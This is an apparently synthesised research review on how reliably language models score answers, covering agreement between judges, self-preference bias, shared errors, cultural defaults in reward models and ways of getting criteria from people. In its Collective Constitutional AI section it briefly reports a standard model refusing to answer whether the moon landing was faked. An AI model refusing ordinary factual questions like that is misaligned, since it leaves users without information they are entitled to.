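Clifford and colleagues measured how often models agree when applying the same written principle. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1) each proposed principles from recorded choices, as in inverse constitutional AI. The researchers then sampled ten principles from each model and had all six models apply all sixty to pairs of responses. They repeated this on three datasets, and also ran the same model more than once.

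| Agreement on | Two different models | One model, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the principle applies | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Which response it favours, if both say it applies | 72.2% | 80.5% |

The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% instead of 72.2%, but its tables show that 73.0% is the figure for a refined set of principles. The abstract rounds to 73%, which makes the difference hard to see, though it is too small to matter.

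Guessing would produce 50% agreement in the second row, so 72.2% is not high. But one model disagrees with itself on about one vote in five, so much of the disagreement between models is noise. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the rest. Suppose that each model has a usual verdict on every pair and departs from it at random, equally often on all pairs. If p is the chance that a vote follows the usual verdict, two runs of one model agree with probability

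$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.805, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 0.89$$

Two models with the same usual verdicts would also agree 80.5% of the time, and two with opposite usual verdicts would agree 19.5% of the time. An average agreement of 72.2% therefore implies that the models' usual verdicts differ on about 14% of pairs. This estimate of how often they disagree about meaning is about half the observed disagreement rate of 27.8%. It is only an approximation, because real noise is probably concentrated on close calls.

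Clifford and colleagues take the gap between 72.2% agreement across models and 80.5% for one model repeated as evidence that models interpret the principles differently. The individual figures suggest the weaker models account for much of this gap. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed with the others on 66% of votes on average. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1, from three different companies, agreed with one another on 78% to 80%, close to the average for one model repeated. A developer who replaced one of these three scorers with another might therefore see little more change than from rerunning the same scorer, though the error margins for these pairs are 7 to 10 points.

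Some disagreement may come from the principles themselves. One principle favours the response that "provides a conclusive and meaningful resolution", and people might also disagree about which response does that. Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak candidates and having a model rewrite borderline ones using examples of their successes and failures. Agreement about which response a principle favours barely changed, at 73.0%, and agreement about whether it applies fell to 80.9%. The rewritten principles contain more exceptions and conditions, which seem to have been hard to apply, particularly for the weakest model.

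The combiner affects the verdict about as much as the scorer does. With the original principles, a language model combiner agreed with a majority vote on 73.4% of comparisons. A rule that follows only the most accurate applicable principle agreed with the majority vote on 83.4%. The language model therefore seems to have used information that the votes don't contain.

The language model matched 64.5% of the human choices, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. When the two disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice, so these figures imply that the language model matched it in about 57% of disagreements. The model evidently used criteria of its own where the list had gaps, and raters shared some of them.

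Refining the principles helped more here. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and their accuracies became almost equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%. A developer could use the majority vote, lose about one percentage point of accuracy, and know how each verdict was reached.

Changing the model that proposes the principles can produce a different explanation of the same choices. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1's list included principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's list favoured responses that invite elaboration or give practical advice about cash flow. The two lists reproduced held-out choices about equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0% respectively. Clifford and colleagues picked this example because the accuracies were close. The example doesn't show how much two lists from the same model would differ.

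### Where criteria transfer between models

Clifford and colleagues averaged over many kinds of principle. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that agreement between models varies widely with the task. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B write criteria for four datasets and use those criteria to score outputs. On two of the datasets, casual dialogue and summaries of biomedical papers, the models also applied criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama.

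They measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the models nearly agree on each output's score and scores differ clearly between outputs, and close to 0 when differences in score come almost entirely from chance and the choice of scorer.

| Criterion | Written by | Dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Llama | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | Llama | 0.73 | 0.03 |
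| Contextual understanding | Llama | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Relevance | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Engagement | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Different models gave similar coherence scores to dialogue, but their coherence scores for biomedical summaries were almost uncorrelated. Siro and colleagues attribute this to the specialist knowledge the summaries require. Part of the drop may be statistical, because the intraclass correlation is also low when all the outputs get similar scores. For example, GPT-4o's scores for the biomedical summaries were the same 92% of the time with and without worked examples in the prompt, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.53.

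Siro and colleagues also found that the models' scores matched people's poorly on the biomedical summaries. With human-written criteria and no worked examples, their correlations with human scores were between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for dialogue. The models agreed less with each other on the summaries too, so in this case their disagreement was a useful warning that their scores didn't match people's.

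Siro and colleagues also argue that each model has its own "evaluation dialect" and interprets its own criteria more effectively than human ones. Their consistency figures don't support the second claim. The models were more consistent with themselves than with people, but they applied human-written criteria as steadily as their own. Siro and colleagues scored the same outputs with and without worked examples. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, the score stayed the same 69% of the time with model-written criteria and 71% with human-written ones, and the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.76.

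### Scorers that favour their own relatives

Some differences between scorers are systematic. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether judges overrate their own answers when scoring against a rubric. On HealthBench, Gemma judges tended to overestimate other Gemma models, and Gemma-4B overestimated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so human-written criteria don't prevent bias in the model that applies them. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify than most.

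A model may also rate its own work highly because the work is good. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with nine teaching assistants at giving feedback on programming students' answers. Three of the researchers rated the feedback on five criteria without knowing its source. They gave o1 an average of 8.5 out of 10, while the assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, with a mean of 7.9. A language model rated its own feedback higher still. Its preference for its own feedback was therefore partly justified, and the researchers could identify the overrating only because people had rated the same feedback.

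The same ambiguity affects a finding about translation. *Co-Eval* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had models translate English into six languages and then rank their own translations against reference translations. In languages they handled less well, the models preferred their own work less often and were more influenced by formatting. Wu and colleagues suggest that less confident models rely less on their own outputs. But a model's translations are also worse in a language it knows badly, so ranking them lower may be correct. Giving judges results from conventional software, such as a check that code runs, reduced self-preference by up to 0.49 on the paper's measure.

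Go and colleagues avoided using the same model by choosing Claude 2 as their judge, but different models can still be connected in subtler ways. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges of models trained on text that another language model wrote. A judge favoured such a model if the text came from the judge itself, from a model in the same family, or from a model that the judge descends from or that descends from the judge. The paper argues that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases. A developer may not know whose output went into a model's training data, so two scorers from different companies can be more closely related than they look.

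These biases are most harmful when developers compare different models. During training, the scored answers usually all come from one model, so a fixed bonus for that model raises every score equally and has no effect. The bias affects training only if some answers resemble the scorer's own style more than others do, in which case training rewards the resemblance.

### Errors that models share

Replacing the scorer can expose only the errors that differ between scorers. Suppose that model m gives answer y the score

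$$s_m(y) = a(y) + g(y) + e_m(y)$$

where a is the score that people would give on reflection, g is an error that all the models make, and e_m is an error peculiar to model m. Subtracting one model's score from another's leaves e₁ − e₂. Both a and g have disappeared, so no comparison between the models can tell them apart. Averaging over many models has the same limitation, because the separate errors tend to cancel out while g stays the same size.

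The strongest models in Clifford and colleagues' experiment showed 78% to 80% agreement with each other, which could come from a correct reading of the principles, a shared misreading, or both.

To measure shared errors, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement is misleading because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions. The paper therefore counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. With four options, models that choose randomly among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. A measure by Goel and colleagues (2025), which the paper discusses, also corrects for accuracy, but it includes agreement on right answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option.

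Two models made the same mistakes more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both accurate. The last result makes it harder to find an independent scorer. A developer who replaces a weak scorer with a strong one gets fewer errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to match those of other strong models. The paper notes a more innocent explanation for part of the pattern, which is that some wrong answers are nearly right and two accurate models may both choose them.

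Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in judges. Across ten language-model judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. They conclude that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches the standard formula for averaging n equally correlated errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

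As n grows, the number of independent judges the panel is worth approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. A panel of ten is still much better than one judge, since the other judges don't share most of each judge's error. But the correlation was higher among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers, so a panel of the best models gains less from its size. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found one system significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors.

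A different kind of scorer may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two kinds were "wrong in the same places".

Scorers can also agree for a better reason, which is that they share a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had language models grade exam answers with a rubric derived from the exam's own materials. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% in the audit of essay judges. The paper found no bias towards longer answers or towards answers from a judge's own model family. Without the rubric, the exam graders gave higher scores and agreed less with each other.

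Almost all the benefit of the rubric came from the official answer, which gave the judges information about a(y) from outside the models, so they didn't have to work out the answer themselves. The judges would have agreed just as closely if the official answer had been wrong, but anyone who knows the subject can check it once for the whole exam. A developer can sometimes give the scorer a similar reference for factuality, but for readability or helpfulness the only comparable reference is usually the judgement of the people who read the answers.

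## Cultural defaults in models and reward models

Culture could be one source of the errors that models share. If most models learned from text that favours the same values, replacing one scorer with another would not expose these errors. Cultural defaults could enter a reward through a reward model built from a language model, or through the attributes that a language model proposes. There is strong evidence that language models have cultural defaults, and good but narrower evidence that reward models keep values from the language models they start from. Hardly anyone has tested whether proposed attributes express cultural defaults.

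### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

Most measurements rely on the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the latest wave had 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2022. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a population speaks as a first language.

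Researchers put the same questions to a language model and measure how far its answer is from people's. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, did this for four models with 101 questions and 13 combinations of language and country. When the possible answers have an order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they use the Wasserstein distance. If there are k options, the model picks option m, and a share p_i of people pick option i, the distance is

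$$d = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\,|i-m|$$

Suppose that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people pick options 1 to 4. If the model picks option 2, the distance is 0.40. If a different prompt moves its answer to option 3, the distance falls to 0.27. No single answer gives a smaller distance, because people disagree. A distance above zero is therefore not by itself evidence of bias.

Errors that point in the same direction are better evidence. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the survey in two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed GPT models on the resulting map of countries.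 *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models prompted to answer as a "typical person" landed in the Catholic European part of the map, and that their answers varied much less than people's.

The survey is an imperfect standard. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that the survey's value dimensions may not be comparable between countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. Users also seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined advice on personal dilemmas instead, but used language models to score how individualist the advice was. If those models score fairly individualist advice as balanced, the study will understate the bias toward individualism.

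### What people choose and what models offer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on everyday requests. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts from a set of 60, covering tasks such as writing help and travel recommendations, and picked one of four responses to each. Two responses were at opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default response from Llama 3.3 70B.

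The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, people's averages spread widely around the balanced point. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, the models' averages fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

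Some of the spread among people is chance. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person saw about 14 of them, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. Even if everyone picked at random among the three scored options, their averages would differ with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.41}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.15$$

The models' averages cover about three times as many prompts, so they would cluster more tightly even if models varied as much as people do. But chance can't explain why people centre on the balanced point and models don't. The GPT-4o judge that placed the models' responses was right on 80% to 91% of responses whose position was already known. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

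This tilt limits what developers can learn from raters. Developers usually sample several responses independently and let a rater choose among them. When models produced sets of four responses this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. A preference for such values would therefore usually be unmeasurable, in the sense described earlier.

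Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They do this by prompting one model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%. The models could evidently express these values but didn't by default.

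The researchers then tested whether models could be trained to prefer each kind of value. A GPT-4o judge chose which responses to PRISM prompts were closer to a given value, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on those choices. With independently sampled responses, even from 21 different models, the trained model beat the original at close to chance rates. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, it won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training responses and scored the results, so people might not see as large a change. But it judged both kinds of sampling, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

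They used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how much people disagree about a prompt instead of treating one rater's choice as everyone's.

### What reward models inherit

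In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether a language model's values persist when developers turn it into a reward model. They gave ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reward model scored every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer.

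The researchers compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and Gemma's ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as expected if it reflects values. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma group had an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama group also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

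The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues used a property of standard training methods to compare them. Training a model π₁ on a reward r, with a penalty for moving too far from π₁, ideally produces a model π₂ that satisfies

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

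where β sets how strongly the reward counts and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The difference between any two models can therefore be treated as a reward that would turn one into the other. The researchers calculated a version of this for turning Gemma into Llama, giving more weight to words that the models were likely to use. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of the two models, and the gap generally grew with size.

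To test how much of the gap preference data can correct, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In tests with different amounts of data, about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to close it. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000.

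This is strong evidence that two reward models can learn different values from the same human choices, but it concerns single words and doesn't involve national cultures. It also can't reveal values that Llama and Gemma share. Christian and colleagues studied reward models that take the whole text as input, not prompted scorers of named attributes. The scorer in the compositional preference model is never trained on people's choices, so any values it inherited would probably remain.

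*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares reward models with people, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle scored each possible answer with seven reward models from 2023 and converted the scores into percentages, as if they were a population's answers. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of demographic groups by closeness of match was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, which would be unexpected if they simply defaulted to the views of highly educated Westerners.

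Part of that result may come from converting scores to percentages. Two answers scored 0.1 apart become about 52% and 48%, while two scored 3 apart become about 95% and 5%. A reward model that barely distinguishes the answers will therefore look most similar to the most divided groups, whichever answers it favours. The consistent ranking is evidence of a shared pattern, but that pattern may not reflect shared opinions.

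Averaging can also make a reward model look neutral when it has opposing preferences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models favoured sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypical sentences about gender and profession.

### Whether proposed attributes carry the same defaults

A direct test would have models propose attributes for the same requests in several languages or countries, then compare their lists with lists from people who live there. Little research of this kind exists. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest, but it concerns images rather than text.

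Johnson and colleagues held workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Across the workshops, participants discussed six objects from their cultures and what makes a picture of each appropriate. The researchers turned the points participants agreed on into yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for the same objects.

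For a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, GPT-4o's rubric required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person can't use. For the mridangam, a South Indian drum, the rubric omitted the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. But for the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, it largely matched the community's criteria. The rubrics were worst for the objects GPT-4o seems to have had the least information about, so these failures look more like gaps in knowledge than a preference for Western values. The first author made the comparisons with community members on the research team. They covered six objects, which is too few to estimate how often such omissions occur.

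Rubrics written by people can also be too specific to one country. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that only 39% of 5,000 criteria applied directly in Japan. By contrast, just 17% of the conversations contained something that didn't fit. Many of the necessary changes may be small. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, had to change details such as emergency telephone numbers, drug names and insurance rules.

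The language a rubric is written in may affect scores. In exploratory checks, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that English answers to Spanish prompts often outscored Spanish answers when the rubric was in English, and that translating the rubric raised the Spanish answers' scores. But translation doesn't determine what a criterion means. Shan and Shao note that respectfulness in Japanese or Korean depends on matching the level of formality to the speakers' relationship. They suggest keeping criteria such as factual accuracy the same everywhere and writing separate ones for matters such as formality.

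*mR3* (2025), a set of multilingual judge models, offers mild evidence against the worry about cultural defaults. Annotators rated its rubrics about equally high in quality across languages with more and less available text. They checked whether each rubric fitted its task and was easy to score with, but a rubric could meet both criteria and still leave out something that matters locally.

### Korean essays scored on a rubric that readers helped write

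A small Korean study illustrates how readers' own criteria can favour what models already do well. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed 30 argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored every essay out of 100 on 16 criteria they had helped to write.

The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' 53.4. Spelling and an appropriate formal style accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap. Readers gave the models' essays full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for style in 70. But students had the highest or joint-highest average for natural Korean phrasing and for both creativity criteria. Readers agreed poorly on these three criteria, with single-reader intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.19, compared with 0.61 for the total score.

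The weights affect the size of the gap. Half the points were for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers drew on. Still, doubling the points for creativity and natural phrasing would take only about 5 points off the models' lead. The readers also already knew which earlier essays came from models when they helped write the rubric. In addition, there were only six student essays.

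The ceiling on spelling and style matters for training because a criterion on which every answer gets full marks can't help a model improve. Differences in reward then come from the remaining criteria, such as creativity. If readers disagree about creativity, a language model's scores may be consistent only because they reflect one model's taste. People helped to write this rubric, so the study shows that having people name the attributes isn't enough to reliably measure the qualities on which students did best. It isn't evidence that model-written lists are worse.

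### Prompting for a culture

Developers might try to solve the problem by telling a model which culture to consider. Wedgwood and colleagues tested several ways to do this on newer models than most earlier studies used. They asked the survey questions in the local language, told the model which country the user came from, or asked it either to answer as someone from that country or to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how much closer each approach brought the model's answers to people's, compared with its unprompted English answers. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

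| Model | Approximate starting distance | Local language | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language had almost no effect or made the results worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models and removed about a fifth of the distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, although Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of those questions. That fraction somewhat understates the improvement, because a single answer can't remove the whole distance when people disagree. Gains were largest on topics such as religion and gender roles, while trust in institutions and democracy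 remained difficult.

The results suggest that a developer should ask a proposer to predict what people in a country would look for in an answer, instead of mentioning where the user lives. Wedgwood and colleagues tested survey answers, so it is unclear whether this would improve a list of attributes. Prompting may also fail to change a reward model. Elle found no evidence that adding context to the prompt could steer her seven reward models away from their biases, but those models are now old.

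A more basic difficulty is that people in the same country have different preferences. In every country that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed, a substantial share of people fell into each combination of the two value dimensions. Even a prompt that perfectly produced the average Brazilian answer would give many Brazilians a response they didn't want.

Adding an attribute such as "suits the user's culture" leaves the scorer to decide what suits that culture. The compositional preference model had an attribute for failing to consider cultural or individual preferences, and the regression gave it a weight near zero. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can recognise a culturally appropriate answer among four, in ten languages. The best averaged 76.5%, against 25% for guessing, and questions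 about values were the hardest. When the researchers altered the answers, weaker reward models reacted more to surface changes, such as removing the name of a culture, than to a change in the cultural fact. A model trained on such a reward could learn to mention a culture without describing it accurately.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge, rewarding it for choosing the right answer and for first writing cultural criteria that made the right choice more likely. Its accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. An existing method for training judges to reason reached 75.5% in a comparable setup, so most of the gain probably came from training in general rather than from the reward for good criteria. Language models also wrote the test answers, although human annotators checked a sample from each culture.

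Another option is to use concrete criteria from the people concerned, but the scorer still needs to be checked. When GPT-4o applied the community rubrics in Johnson and colleagues' study, it agreed with a human annotator about whether a cane was white in 98% of pictures, but about whether braille dots formed a valid pattern in only 39%. It also approved 17% of the pictures of Kerala's racing boats, although the annotator judged that none met all the community's criteria.

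## Attributes that raters supply

If language models leave out attributes that people care about, developers can ask people to name the attributes instead. But people also leave out attributes that they fail to notice, remember or put into words. Asking them improves a reward only if their lists have smaller gaps than the model's, or gaps different enough that combining the lists helps.

### Written reasons

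The simplest way to get attributes from raters is to have them explain each choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected explanations for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. One rater preferred a response for "its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which names one attribute that could apply to any answer and one that applies only to answers about parenting. Someone then has to condense thousands of such remarks into a short list. If a language model does this, it may drop the unusual ones.

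The attributes a rater doesn't mention can be informative too. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of a person who picks a mushroom for its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight doesn't matter to them. But raters also leave attributes out because they have little room to write. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset whose raters explained their choices in one or two sentences. A keyword search linked 49.4% of the explanations to correctness and 31.2% to verbosity. For an earlier dataset with no such limit, raters wrote more than twice as much and mentioned every attribute in the search more often.

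Instructions also affect the reasons raters give. In the same dataset, raters of code mentioned verbosity more often than raters of general answers (38.0% against 31.3%), probably because their guidelines told them to consider whether the code had enough comments. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters wrote down their main reason for preferring one research report to another after the guidelines had asked them to consider four dimensions. Reasons collected this way are likely to repeat the researchers' vocabulary.

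The type of judgement also affects which attributes raters supply. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who ranked two responses wrote about the differences between them, for instance that one was "a bit unnatural". People who gave ratings mainly wrote about what made each response good. Asking raters to compare pairs is therefore the better way for developers to learn what separates a better answer from a worse one.

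### The repertory grid

In 1955, the psychologist George Kelly published the repertory grid, a method in which a person looks at three things and says how two of them are alike and how the third differs. The person doesn't have to explain any choices. Kelly used the method to study how people see others in their lives, but it also works for chatbot answers.

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A says to send a demand letter and states a 14-day deadline as fact. Answer B explains how to write the letter, says the deadline depends on where the tenant lives, and asks for the location. Answer C says it can't tell which rules apply and recommends a local advice service. A rater compares every pair of answers, names the two ends of each dimension, and scores all three answers on each dimension from 1 to 5.

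| Similar pair | What they share (5) | How the third differs (1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Admits what it doesn't know | Acts as if it knows my case | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| A and B | Gives me something to do today | Sends me somewhere else | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A and C | Finishes in one go | Asks me a question first | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The first dimension is candour, which the rater noticed by comparing the three answers, because Answer A lacked it and the other two didn't. Naming both ends of a dimension also makes its meaning clearer. One rater might consider "hesitant" the opposite of "confident", while another might choose "honest", and a developer who had only the word "confident" couldn't tell which the rater meant.

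The rater never says how much a dimension matters, so developers can estimate that separately from the rater's choices. But the grid can reveal only differences among the answers the rater sees. Ten answers form 120 sets of three, so a rater has time for only a few. None of the reward systems described so far uses a grid, so its value for this purpose is untested.

### Collective Constitutional AI

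Developers can also ask the public for general principles instead of reactions to particular answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this with constitutional AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the population in age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

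To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and the measure multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement s:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

One of the two groups was nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have scored only 0.38, even with the support of about three quarters of all participants.

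*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The selection rule was stricter than majority rule, since a large minority could block a statement. But a small minority could get a statement adopted only if nearly everyone else agreed with it.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and included a principle about being adaptable to people with disabilities. Asking people produced attributes that Anthropic's constitution lacked. But Anthropic's employees compiled that constitution, partly from published sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the comparison doesn't show what a language model would have missed.

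The researchers may also have caused some of the overlap. They started the vote with 21 statements they had written, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think these are unlikely to have made a material difference among the 275 statements. But in trial runs without starting statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise, so the examples clearly influenced what people wrote.

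Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one public and one standard. The public and standard models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

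On political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial model, and an impartial model won't reproduce their opinions. Comparing a model's survey answers with a population's is therefore a poor test of whether the model behaves as that population wants.

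People who compared the two models found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harm, the standard model's rating was 22 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This score appears as harmlessness in the paper's text but as harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

In this process, the public supplied only the names of the attributes. A language model decided which response satisfied each principle and how to resolve conflicts between principles. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had investigated whether a model trained with constitutional AI follows a specific principle.

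### Criteria that change during grading

Principles drafted in advance also depend on people knowing what they want before they have seen any answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't. Nine professionals who worked with language models tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. They started with a task in which a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They chose criteria, with optional suggestions from GPT-4, and marked outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then looked for checks that matched their marks.

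The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants wanted new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and some went back to change earlier grades. They also interpreted the same rule differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for hashtag symbols in the output and matched only the second participant's grades.

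This suggests that a list written before anyone has seen answers will be incomplete, whoever writes it. This may be why GPT-4o's rubrics improved so much in Shen and colleagues' study once it was given sample answers. Early lists can still be useful despite drift. The annotators in RubricBench worked from the instructions alone, and their rubrics were far better than the models'.

People's criteria may sometimes drift toward the model's habits. Two participants at first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could do. A developer could distinguish these explanations by showing the same people outputs from a better system and checking whether they return to the stricter rule.

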